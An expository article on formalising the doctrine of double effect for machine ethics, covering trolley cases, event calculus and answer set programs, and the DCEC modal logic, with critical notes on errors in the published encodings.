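# Encoding moral principles in logic for robots: the doctrine of double effect and the limits of formal ethics

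## The doctrine of double effect and the idea of putting it in logic

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about acts that do both good and harm. It permits an agent to cause some grave harms as side effects of pursuing a good end, but forbids causing the same harms as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine, and philosophers, doctors and lawyers now also discuss it outside the Church. Since the mid-2000s, a few groups of computer scientists and philosophers have tried to write it and some other moral principles as formulas in logic, so that a machine can check an act against them before carrying it out.

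Such a machine has to tell apart cases like these two from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, though she argued the opposite in 2008. Everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong.

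If a robot in the bystander's place has only the outcomes to go on, the two cases are identical, because in both, one person dies if it acts and five die if it does not. The robot will throw the switch and push the man if it counts deaths, and will do neither if it has a flat rule against killing. To treat the cases differently, it needs the causal order of events, so that it can work out that the trolley stops because it hits the man from the bridge, whereas the death on the side track stops nothing. It also needs a description of what it is trying to bring about, a value for each result, and a list of acts that are wrong whatever they lead to.

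Thomson considered a quick test for the causal part, which is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could do so at the switch but not on the bridge. She found the test too simple because of a third case, the loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the one workman keeps the trolley from reaching them. The agent needs him there, but Thomson did not believe that an extra stretch of track could make a major moral difference.

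### The four conditions

The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), set out what is still a standard version of the doctrine. A person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
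3. The bad effect does not bring about the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Throwing the switch meets all four conditions. Pushing the man fails the third, the means condition. On most readings it also fails the second, because an agent who wants an end also intends the means to it.

The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. In the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* of his *Summa Theologica*, he argued that an act can have two effects, only one of them intended, and that the intended effect determines the act's moral character. A man may therefore fight off an attacker to save his own life, even if the attacker dies, as long as he uses no more force than he needs. Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern principle. If by "intend" Aquinas meant only the ultimate goal, the defender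 may choose the attacker's death as a means, which the third condition rules out. Mangan argued that the word covers means too. On his account, theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries applied the idea to separate problems such as killing in war. Domingo de Santa Teresa treated it broadly enough in 1647 to cover all of moral theology, and Jean-Pierre Gury gave it its full modern form in a textbook first published in 1850.

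Anyone who wants to encode the doctrine has to choose among versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also quotes a Catholic formulation on which an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so, and adds a fifth condition, that agents try to minimise the harm they foresee. Either addition requires the robot to compare an act with its alternatives instead of examining it alone. Traditional Catholic use also makes the ban on harmful means absolute. In a weaker, secular version, a harm that serves as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect. A programmer can encode the absolute ban as a yes-or-no test, but the weaker version needs a scale that somebody has to set.

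The doctrine entered modern secular debate largely through the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She separated what an agent directly intends, as an end or as a means, from what the agent only foresees, and compared two people who each trade one life for five. The driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man and away from five. A judge frames and executes an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Most people accept the first act and are appalled by the second. The doctrine explains why, because the judge's plan works only if the innocent man dies, whereas the driver would still save the five if the man on the track survived.

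Foot ultimately rejected this explanation. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth who cannot move. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, since it helps no one, and five lives outweigh one, so the doctrine appears to allow making the gas. Yet doing so seems wrong. Foot concluded that our judgments in such cases rest mainly on the duty to avoid injuring people, which is stricter than the duty to aid them. She also raised what philosophers now call the closeness problem. Explorers who dynamite a fat man out of the mouth of a flooding cave cannot plausibly claim that they intended only to move him and merely foresaw his death. But nobody had the clear criterion a programmer needs for deciding when a harm is so close to the aim that it counts as part of it.

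A medical example shows how the doctrine's verdict can depend on intention. A doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine, foreseeing that it may shorten the patient's life. The doctrine permits this because giving a painkiller is not wrong in itself, the doctor aims at relief, the relief comes from the drug and not from the death, and severe pain at the end of life is a grave reason. A second doctor who gives the same dose to end the suffering by ending the patient's life fails the second and third conditions, although the outward act is the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the example rests on a medical mistake, because opioids that doctors dose properly for pain are unlikely to hasten death. The example is still a useful illustration, but a robot programmed with the false premise would try to resolve a dilemma that does not exist, and might withhold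 the drug.

### Formulas, proofs and events

A formula is a sentence in an artificial language with an exact grammar. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, gave a general description of proof-checked robot ethics, a method that Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already implemented in 2005. One of the paper's introductory examples is about as small as a logical argument can be. It has two premises:

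```
Loves(mary, tom)
for all x and y: if Loves(x, y) then Loves(y, x)
```

Together these formulas make up a premise set, which one takes as given. A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Here, substituting Mary for x and Tom for y in the second premise gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary". The first premise is the "if" part, so Loves(tom, mary) follows. No step requires any knowledge of love, so a program can check each one. A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs by itself. The second premise is untrue of many couples, but the proof is still correct because a proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true.

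The language of the example is first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, predicates, "all" and "some". To reason about acts one also needs time. Many encodings therefore use the event calculus, a set of axioms that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Its basic notion is the fluent, a fact that can change, such as a drip running or a person being alive. Suppose a nurse opens the valve of a drip at time 1 and closes it at time 5:

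```
Happens(open, 1),   Initiates(open, running)
HoldsAt(running, 3)
Happens(close, 5),  Terminates(close, running)
```

The first and third lines are premises. The middle line follows from the general axiom that a fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. By the same axiom, the drip is no longer running at time 6. Without such an axiom, the programmer would have to write down separately everything that opening a valve leaves unchanged.

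Logic programs commonly establish that "no event has terminated it" by negation as failure, which treats a sentence as false when the program cannot prove it. If a second nurse closes the valve at time 4 and nobody tells the robot, it will wrongly conclude that the patient is still getting the drug.

### Acting only on a proof

First-order logic and the event calculus have no symbol for "ought". Standard deontic logic adds one, which turns a sentence P into "it ought to be the case that P". Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted obligations that belong to particular agents, so they used a later system in which one can write that a given robot ought to see to it that P. In words, their version of the ban on harming humans, part of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, is that for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that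 p does not obtain.

They propose that robots perform only acts they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. For the premises of the proof, humans select and formalise an ethical code, then add general truths about time, events and actions, and local facts such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works. The paper does not endorse a particular ethical theory. Overseers could even combine theories, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a stricter rule for mercy killing. When the automated search produces no verdict, the robot pauses what it is doing and human overseers consider the question.

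Requiring a robot to prove that an act is permissible before performing it is stricter than only barring acts it can prove are forbidden. If the robot's premises are insufficient to prove either, it will do nothing under the first rule but act under the second. Doing nothing can also kill a patient in an intensive care unit.

The paper's worked example takes place in such a unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. R2 could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The example ranks the four possible combinations of behaviour, and the best is the one in which both robots refrain. It then supposes four candidate codes in turn and asks whether a prover can derive the best outcome from each:

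| Code | What it obliges the robots to do | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 must end life support | No |
| J* | As J, and R2 must delay the painkiller | No |
| O | R2 must not delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | As O, and R1 must not end life support | Yes |

Code O fails because it leaves R1 free to do either. Under O*, assuming the robots carry out their obligations, neither harm occurs and the best outcome follows.

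The derivation is sound but contains little moral reasoning. The rule that R1 must not kill one patient for the sake of five was written into code O* by hand, and the prover only connects that rule with the ranking. A principle like double effect would have to derive the rule from general conditions and the facts of the ward, and give a different answer in a case where the death was a side effect.

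Bringsjord and colleagues gave three reasons for working this way. Ethicists already state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and argue over them using logic, so a formal version stays close to its source. Logic has also served computer science well. The third reason is trust, because a robot that passes many tests may still fail the next one, while a proof about its behaviour also covers untested cases. The proof also provides a record that the system can put into ordinary English and an overseer can go through line by line.

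The proof applies to the ward as the premises describe it, so it does not guarantee anything about the ward itself. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that machine ethics had not yet squarely faced the problem of getting correct input to the ethical reasoner, and that a robot would also need to infer the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with.

The 2006 paper acknowledges three difficulties with its method. The first is speed, although the paper expects that a realistic application would need no more than about four million formulas, which provers could already handle. The second is scope. The method cannot be applied where humans cannot formulate an ethical code, and the paper advises against building robots for life-or-death situations of that kind. The third and hardest is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought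 to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient beforehand that he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He does not perform it. All four statements could be true together, but in standard deontic logic the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, the last two imply that he ought not to, and an axiom excludes having both. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that had to reason about Jones could prove every act permissible. Other deontic logics avoid this problem, so the choice of logic affects the robot's safety.

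### Why double effect

A flat prohibition quickly fails in a dilemma. Under the formalised version of Asimov's law, a robot in the switch case ought to see to it that the one workman does not die, and ought to see to it that the five do not die, but it cannot do both. Double effect is meant for situations in which every option involves harm. It is also a short list of conditions joined by "and", which to a programmer looks much like a specification.

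Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gave further reasons for automating the doctrine. It draws on both main rival families of ethical theory, because applying it requires classifying acts as forbidden or allowed and measuring how good or bad their results are. Surveys suggest that ordinary people judge dilemmas in line with it, and many legal systems give intention a similar role. They concluded that the doctrine in a sense transcends the dispute over which ethical theory is right.

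That last claim is too strong. Some consequentialists regard the reluctance to push the man off the bridge as irrational, and other philosophers hold that an agent's intentions bear on how well the agent reasoned, not on whether the act was permissible. Programming a robot to follow double effect means rejecting both views. The doctrine's supporters also give reasons to doubt that it suits a machine. Mangan called it "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula" but a guide to prudent judgement, and noted that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases. The Catholic ethicist Peter Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, describes it as a threshold test that people must apply with the appropriate virtues. Those who encode the doctrine in logic programs, modal logic or causal models assume that they can preserve enough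 of it without a person's prudent judgement.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that bet. Someone has to write the conditions out in full and get a program to derive verdicts from them. That is a real achievement, but a modest one if the programmer already knew which verdicts were wanted in the switch and footbridge cases. Mathematical results limit what any theorem prover can decide and which principles are consistent with each other. Philosophers can construct cases in which an encoding permits what it should forbid, and psychologists can compare its verdicts with people's answers to the same cases. A working robot also has to draw its premises from sensors, records and conversation, and finish the proof in time to act.

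## Encodings as logic programs: deriving the verdict from a model of events

A logic program is a list of rules, each of which gives a conclusion and the conditions for drawing it. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, a project that dates from 2007, used such rules to encode six trolley cases, including the switch, footbridge and loop cases. In one variant of the footbridge case, either a heavy man called John or a heavy rock is within the bystander's reach, and a pair of rules covers both possibilities:

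```
stand_near(john) if not stand_near(rock)
stand_near(rock) if not stand_near(john)
```

The word "not" stands for negation as failure. A solver tests candidate sets of facts to find which situations the rules allow. Suppose the candidate contains only stand_near(john). The lower rule's condition is then false, so the solver deletes that rule. The upper rule's condition is true, so that rule yields stand_near(john). The remaining rules yield exactly the candidate, so it is an answer set. The set with only the rock also passes. A set with both fails because both conditions are then false, and no rule is left to support either fact. The empty set fails because both rules then yield facts it lacks. Programmers call this method answer set programming. A rule can also have "false" as its conclusion, and the solver then rejects any set that meets the rule's conditions.

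### Intentional killing as a label

In Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs, each answer set describes one possible decision and what follows from it. These are the main rules for the switch and footbridge cases, with capital letters for variables and commas for "and":

```
Switch
turn_side                  if consider(throwing_switch)
kill(1)                    if human(X), on_side(X), turn_side
end(save_men, ni_kill(N))  if turn_side, kill(N)

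Footbridge
on_track(X)                if consider(shove(X))
stop_train(X)              if on_track(X), heavy(X)
kill(1)                    if human(X), on_track(X)
end(save_men, i_kill(N))   if human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)
```

The label i_kill marks an intentional killing and ni_kill an unintentional one. Another rule derives "false" from any intentional killing, which removes the option of pushing the man. The program then drops any remaining option in which more people die than in another. It throws the switch but does not push the man off the bridge, and if there is a rock next to him it pushes the rock. In all six cases its choices match the judgments most people gave in psychological studies.

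Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that such a program is simply "told" whether an outcome fits the ethical rule. The programmer has already labelled which killings are intentional, and the constraint only checks that label. Every new dilemma therefore needs a new program, and a programmer could give the same conditions opposite labels in different stories.

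The objection is right about the switch but slightly harsh about the other cases. The last footbridge rule does include a reason for its label, namely that a human being stops the train. Much the same rule, paired with one for inanimate objects, also handles a case in which a man stands on the side track in front of a heavy rock. There the rock stops the trolley, so the man's death gets the label ni_kill. But the programmers had to recognize for themselves that using a human obstacle amounts to intentional killing, because the program has no general account of means from which to derive this.

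The dependence on labels is clear in how Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded a rival principle, the philosopher Frances Kamm's principle of triple effect. The principle allows an agent to act *because* a harm will occur, but not *in order that* it occur. It permits turning the trolley in the loop case, where the man is already on the track, but forbids pushing a man onto an empty loop. To encode it, they gave these two outcomes different labels and banned one of them.

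### Removing the harm and checking the goal

In later work the same two researchers dropped the labels. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2015), in *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*, tested whether a harm is a means by working out what would have happened without it. They compared terror bombing, which kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending a war, with tactical bombing, which destroys a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby:

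| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| end_war if terror_civilians | end_war if target_military |
| terror_civilians if kill_civilians | target_military if tactical_bombing |
| kill_civilians if target_civilians | kill_civilians if tactical_bombing |
| target_civilians if terror_bombing | |

The program first searches for an explanation of the observed facts, that civilians died and the war ended, and in each case finds the bombing. It then disables the rule that leads to kill_civilians, sets that fact to false, and checks whether end_war still follows. In the terror case it does not, so the deaths are a means and the bombing is impermissible. In the tactical case the war still ends, so the deaths are a side effect. The test closely resembles Thomson's, except that hers removes the person rather than the harm.

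This answers about half of the objection, because the program now works out whether the harm is a means from causal rules that contain no moral labels. The programmer still writes those rules afresh for each case and picks out the harm and the goal. These choices can change the verdict. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, gives an example in which two allied countries bomb civilians together, and either country's killings are enough to terrorise the enemy. If the program removes only one country's killings, the war still ends, so it classes those deaths as a side effect. To get the expected verdict, Pereira and Saptawijaya treated the allies as a single agent and removed both sets of killings at once.

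### A world of events without ethics

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wanted to use one description of the world for many dilemmas. Their program has a lower layer of facts about events, free of moral terms, and an upper layer that applies the doctrine to those facts. The lower layer is a version of the event calculus with two kinds of event. An action occurs if its preconditions hold and the agent chooses it. An automatic event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, unless an event with higher priority is possible at the same moment.

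Their trolley world needs four types of event:

| Event | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| switch (action) | The train is on section 0 of the main track | The train leaves the main track for section 0 of the side track |
| push (action) | The man is on the bridge | The man is on section 2 of the main track |
| run (automatic) | The train is on some section | The train is on the next section |
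| crash (automatic) | The train and a group of people are on the same section | The group is no longer alive, and the train is no longer on that section |

The train starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4 of the same track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and one is on the bridge. Crash has priority over run, so a train that hits someone stops.

The program traces causes through this world with a few general rules, of which these are the core:

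```
Consequence(E, F)    if Effect(E, F), Occurs(E, T), Holds(F, T+1)
Consequence(F, E)    if Precondition(F, E), Holds(F, T), Occurs(E, T)
Consequence(D1, D3)  if Consequence(D1, D2), Consequence(D2, D3)
```

The first line makes a fluent F a consequence of an event E if F is an effect of E, E occurs, and F holds at the next moment. The second makes an event a consequence of any fluent that was among its preconditions. The third makes the consequence relation transitive. Pushing the man puts him on section 2, and his being there is a precondition of the crash, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

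Berreby and colleagues chose this definition over one that defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she does not. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but her throw still caused it to break. Their rules identify her throw as the cause because they follow only the chain of events that took place.

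### Prevention

A chain of actual events is not enough for the trolley problem. When the agent throws the switch, the good result is that the train does not hit the five, and an event that never occurs has no place in the chain. One remedy would be to simulate the world with and without the action and compare the results. Berreby and colleagues preferred to stay within a single answer set, and used the lists of preconditions and effects to define prevention. One event prevents another if:

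1. it ends a fluent on which the other event depends, directly or through a series of further events;
2. the other event's remaining preconditions hold;
3. the other event does not occur.

For the first condition the program needs a second causal relation, HypConsequence (for "hypothetical consequence"), which links events and fluents that could lead to one another, whether or not they do. For example, a train on section 0 could run to section 1, and so on as far as the five people on section 4. The second condition ensures that an action is not credited with preventing something that was not going to happen. If the five had already walked off the track, throwing the switch would not have prevented their deaths. The third covers the possibility that the event happens anyway by another route.

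This definition and the counterfactual test give different verdicts if a boulder on section 3 would have stopped the train anyway, so that pushing the man kills him without saving anyone. On the counterfactual test, the five survive even without the collision with the man, so his death is a side effect and the means condition does not forbid the push. In the Paris program, the train's collision with the man still counts as preventing its collision with the five, because HypConsequence includes the route along the track whether or not something blocks it. The program's answer is more plausible, but it also shows that the definition does not guarantee that the prevented event would otherwise have happened, although Berreby and colleagues thought it did.

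### From events to a verdict

The upper layer begins with rights, which the program treats as a special class of fluent. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, desirable if it brings one about, and otherwise indifferent. In the trolley world, the relevant right is being alive, so every crash that kills someone is undesirable.

The doctrine's first condition forbids an action that is undesirable in itself. Pushing the man satisfies this condition because its only direct effect is to move him from one place to another. This result depends on which effects the programmer lists as direct. Some other programs made the death a direct effect of pulling the lever. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that this makes pulling the lever intrinsically bad, much like shooting someone.

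For the means condition there are four rules, because an agent can do good by causing a good event or preventing a bad one, and can do harm by causing a bad event or preventing a good one. Each rule makes an act impermissible if the following pattern holds:

| The act... | ...a first event that is... | The first event... | ...a second event that is... |
|---|---|---|---|
| causes | undesirable | causes | desirable |
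| causes | undesirable | prevents | undesirable |
| prevents | desirable | prevents | undesirable |
| prevents | desirable | causes | desirable |

As printed, the rules in the bottom two rows can never apply. They require the act to prevent the first event, so that event does not occur, but they also require the same event to cause or prevent something else. Under the program's definitions, only an event that occurs can do that. A robot that helped five patients by blocking the treatment of a sixth would therefore pass the means test. The mistake does not affect the trolley verdicts, which depend on the second row.

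The solver has to choose exactly one of the two actions, and it rejects any answer set that contains an impermissible one. The published output for both choices runs as follows:

| Time | If the agent throws the switch | If the agent pushes the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The train moves to section 0 of the side track | The man lands on section 2, and the train runs to section 1 |
| 1 | The train runs to section 1 of the side track | The train runs to section 2 |
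| 2 | The train runs to section 2 of the side track | The train hits the man and stops |
| 3 | The train runs to section 3 of the side track | |
| 4 | The train hits the one person there | |
| What prevents the crash into the five | The switch | The crash into the man |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

In both columns the action leads to a fatal crash and the five survive. At the switch, the action itself prevents the crash into the five by taking the train off the main track at time 0, and the death four steps later prevents nothing. On the bridge, the push causes the crash into the man, and that undesirable event prevents another, the crash into the five. This matches the second row of the rules, so the solver discards the push and returns a single answer set containing the switch.

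The output also contains an error. At time 0 the train both continues along the main track and is switched off it, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. The duplicate disappears a moment later and doesn't affect the verdict here. But every moral conclusion depends on the lower layer, so a similar error elsewhere could change a verdict.

The design lets a change in the facts change the verdict without anyone relabelling the killing. Suppose the programmer alters the rule for run so that section 3 of the side track leads back to the five. The crash into the person on the side track now blocks a route to the five and so prevents their deaths. Throwing the switch therefore becomes impermissible, which is the verdict of double effect on the loop case.

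### Counting people

The proportionality condition compares how many people each event involves. Using the switch causes a crash involving one person and prevents a crash involving five, so it passes. If the programmer reverses the numbers, with one person on the main track and five on the side track, the harm outweighs the good and using the switch becomes impermissible. Pushing the man remains impermissible. Since the program must select one of the two actions, it has no answer set, whereas a human bystander would do nothing.

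The rule forbids an action only if the harm it causes is strictly greater than the harm it prevents, so the agent may turn the trolley from one person towards another. The rule also compares events in pairs instead of adding up their harms. An action that caused three crashes with two deaths each, and prevented one crash with five deaths, would pass every comparison even though it led to one more death overall.

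Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, criticised the program for basing proportionality only on numbers of lives. In their alternative, someone specifies which bad facts are proportionate to which good ones. In their example, Sam steals a candy, feels guilty and gets punished. He thinks the candy is worth the guilt but not the punishment. The theft fails if every bad fact must be proportionate to some good one, but passes if every good fact only needs some bad fact proportionate to it. The logic doesn't determine which criterion to use, so the programmer has to make that moral judgment.

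### Two modelling choices

Mangan's version of the doctrine has separate conditions for intention and for means. Berreby and colleagues merged them, reasoning that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. Their program therefore does not represent what the agent wants. A bystander who throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track gets the same verdict as one who wants to save the five. Researchers who encode the doctrine in modal logic have objected that such systems cannot represent mental states.

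The merger can also make the program too strict. Suppose the person on the side track dies and a hospital uses his organs to save a stranger. The agent never thought of the stranger, but an undesirable event has caused a desirable one, so the rule in the top row forbids throwing the switch. The counterfactual method avoids this result because the programmer names the agent's goal, saving the five, which does not depend on the death.

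The other choice is to treat the crash as a single event that both ends a life and stops the train. If the programmer instead split it into a collision that stops the train and a death that follows from the collision, the collision would not end a right and the death would not prevent anything. None of the four rules would then apply, and the program would permit the agent to push the man. The verdict on the footbridge therefore depends on how finely the programmer divides events, which is a form of Foot's closeness problem.

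### Later work on causes

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the program into replaceable modules for events, causes, what is good and what is right. Its example is a doctor who chooses between three treatments, each for 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it kills. When the measure of good is helpfulness, double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means. The program selects Gamma when it uses a utilitarian module instead.

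When the measure is the right to life, double effect permits Alpha as well, and the utilitarian module picks Alpha. This is because the rights module counts an event as good if it involves people and ends no right, so the 65 patients for whom Alpha does nothing count in Alpha's favour. This version also adds up good and bad effects, which removes the problem with pairwise comparison. But its means rule covers only a bad event that causes a good one, not one that prevents harm. For the rule to cover the push from the bridge, a programmer would have to add the rescue of the five as a separate event.

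A year later, *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added omissions and distinguished causing an event from enabling another agent's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat then harms Sam, John enabled Pat's action, but Pat caused the harm. The paper also brought back counterfactuals as a supplementary check, comparing alternative versions of a scenario to see, for instance, whether anyone could have avoided the outcome.

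The 2015 program allows at most one automatic event at a time, which rules out many ordinary situations. Sarmiento and colleagues removed that limit and considered two factories on a lake, one making loudspeakers and the other medicines. Either factory's waste is enough to cut off a village's drinking water. If both discharge at once, the village would still have lost its water if only one had discharged, so neither factory is a cause under the but-for test. Sarmiento and colleagues instead used a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. Each discharge meets this test, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory discharges first, it alone is the cause.

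Sarmiento and colleagues proved that their answer set program derives all the causal relations that fit their definition and no others. They kept the definition free of judgments about blame. They also left out what agents know and believe, which they noted is easier to represent in modal logics.

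## An encoding in modal logic with a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord encoded double effect in formulas that include the robot's intentions. They criticised the logic programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya and of Berreby and colleagues for having no safe way to represent mental states. Their own encoding uses a logic with special symbols for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and a theorem prover for that logic. They stated the doctrine as five conditions in English and turned four of them into formulas.

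### Why knowledge does not fit into first-order logic

Their case against plain first-order logic rests on a proof of five lines. An agent, a, knows that the killer is the person who owns the knife. The agent does not know that Moe is the killer, although Moe does own the knife. With K as an ordinary predicate for "knows", the proof runs:

```
1  K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))    premise
2  not K(a, Killer(Moe))         premise
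3  Moe = owner(knife)            premise
4  K(a, Killer(Moe))             from 1 and 3
5  contradiction                 from 2 and 4
```

The three premises could all be true, so the mistake is in line 4. First-order logic allows replacing a name with another name for the same thing wherever it occurs. This keeps a true sentence about Moe's height true, but it can turn a true sentence about what somebody knows into a false one. Logicians call a context extensional if the replacement always preserves truth there, and intensional (with an s) if it does not.

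Intentions are also intensional. Suppose a robot intends to give penicillin to the patient in bed 4, not knowing that this is the only patient on the ward who is allergic to it. If "intends" is an ordinary predicate, it follows that the robot intends to give penicillin to the allergic patient, and an accident would be wrongly classified as an intended harm.

The earlier logic programs have no symbol for what an agent knows or believes, so the contradiction cannot arise in them. The criticism is about what would happen if someone added such a symbol. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite their own earlier work, in which more careful first-order treatments of knowledge and belief still led to inconsistencies.

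### Operators and rules

Their logic is the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC. It adds modal operators to the event calculus. A modal operator is a symbol that applies to a whole sentence, and these are the ones in DCEC:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at time t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | Agent a desires at time t that φ |
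| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at time t that φ |
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | It is common knowledge at time t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | Agent a tells agent b at time t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | If φ holds, agent a ought at time t to see to it that χ |

The sentence inside an operator can contain further operators, so one can write that a robot knows that a nurse believes the drip is running. Researchers had already used versions of the calculus to model akrasia (giving in to a temptation to act against one's principles) and a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief.

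Most modal logics take "a knows that φ" to mean that φ is true in every possible world compatible with what a knows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and define operators such as "knows" entirely by rules of inference. An agent knows whatever it perceives and believes whatever it knows, and whatever it knows is true. If one agent tells another something, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. Agents also know and believe everything that follows from what they know and believe. This is not true of people, but the researchers consider it a closer fit for organisations and other deliberate actors.

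The operator O includes the circumstance in which a duty applies. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, this prevents the standard contradictions in deontic logic, such as the one in Chisholm's puzzle about Jones.

For double effect, the most important rule is the one that turns a duty into an intention:

```
B(a, t, φ)
B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ))
O(a, t, φ, χ)
----------------------
K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))
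```

If an agent believes that φ holds, believes that it ought to see to χ in that case, and really ought to, then it intends χ and knows that it does. For example, a robot intends to replace a drip if it believes that the drip is empty and correctly believes that it ought to replace empty drips. The rule describes a perfectly conscientious agent, one that intends to fulfil every duty it recognises. Programmers therefore decide much of what a robot intends when they write down its duties.

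Later the same year, in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) set out a version of DCEC with another rule, that an agent that intends something at one moment perceives it at a later one. Since perception implies knowledge and knowledge implies truth, whatever the agent intends comes about. They acknowledged that this leaves out agents that fail to carry out their intentions. A robot that intended to replace the drip could prove that it would do so, even if it had not yet found a new one.

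### The conditions in words and symbols

The conditions apply to an act α that an agent a performs at time t, and a programmer has to supply the following:

- Γ, the premises, which cover physics, the facts of the case, and what the agent knows and believes;
- σ, a sentence describing the situation;
- μ, a utility function, which gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive if the fluent is good and negative if it is bad;
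- γ, a threshold above zero that the net good must exceed;
- H, the time horizon, which is the last moment whose effects count.

In words, the act complies with the doctrine if:

1. **F1:** the act is not forbidden;
2. **F2:** its net utility up to the horizon is greater than γ;
3. **F3a:** the agent intends at least one of the good effects;
4. **F3b:** the agent intends none of the bad effects;
5. **F4:** no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

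Below, Γ ⊢ means "the premises prove" and Γ ⊬ means "the premises do not prove". The set α_I contains the fluents that the act initiates, and α_T contains those it terminates. An act can do good by starting something good or ending something bad, so F3a and F3b each have two parts.

```
F1   Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

F2   Γ ⊢ Σ [ Σ μ(f, y)  −  Σ μ(f, y) ]  >  γ
         y   f in α_I     f in α_T
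     for moments y from t+1 to H

F3a  Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y))    for some good f in α_I
      or I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y))   for some bad f in α_T

F3b  Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y))    for every bad f in α_I
     Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y))   for every good f in α_T

F4   Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f, t1), Holds(g, t2))
     for every bad f and good g up to H
```

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". F4 has three other versions, which cover harms and benefits that consist in something *not* being the case.

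The formula for F1 above differs from the one in the paper, which has an extra negation sign in front of O. With that sign, an act passes if the premises do not prove that it is permissible. A forbidden act would then pass, and an act that the robot could prove permissible would fail. In the prose of both the preprint and the version Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the condition is that the act is not forbidden. Elsewhere the paper lists a formula with the same extra sign under the heading "Prohibitions", so the sign appears to be a mistake in how they wrote "forbidden". F1 matches the prose if it requires that the premises do not prove the act is forbidden.

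This reading makes F1 weaker than the rule Bringsjord and his colleagues had proposed in 2006, under which a robot performs only acts it can prove permissible. An act the programmer forgot to forbid passes F1. F3b is also satisfied when a proof is missing, so a robot counts as having no bad intention if its premises don't mention one. F2 and F4, however, require a proof, so gaps in the premises about values or causes make the robot more cautious.

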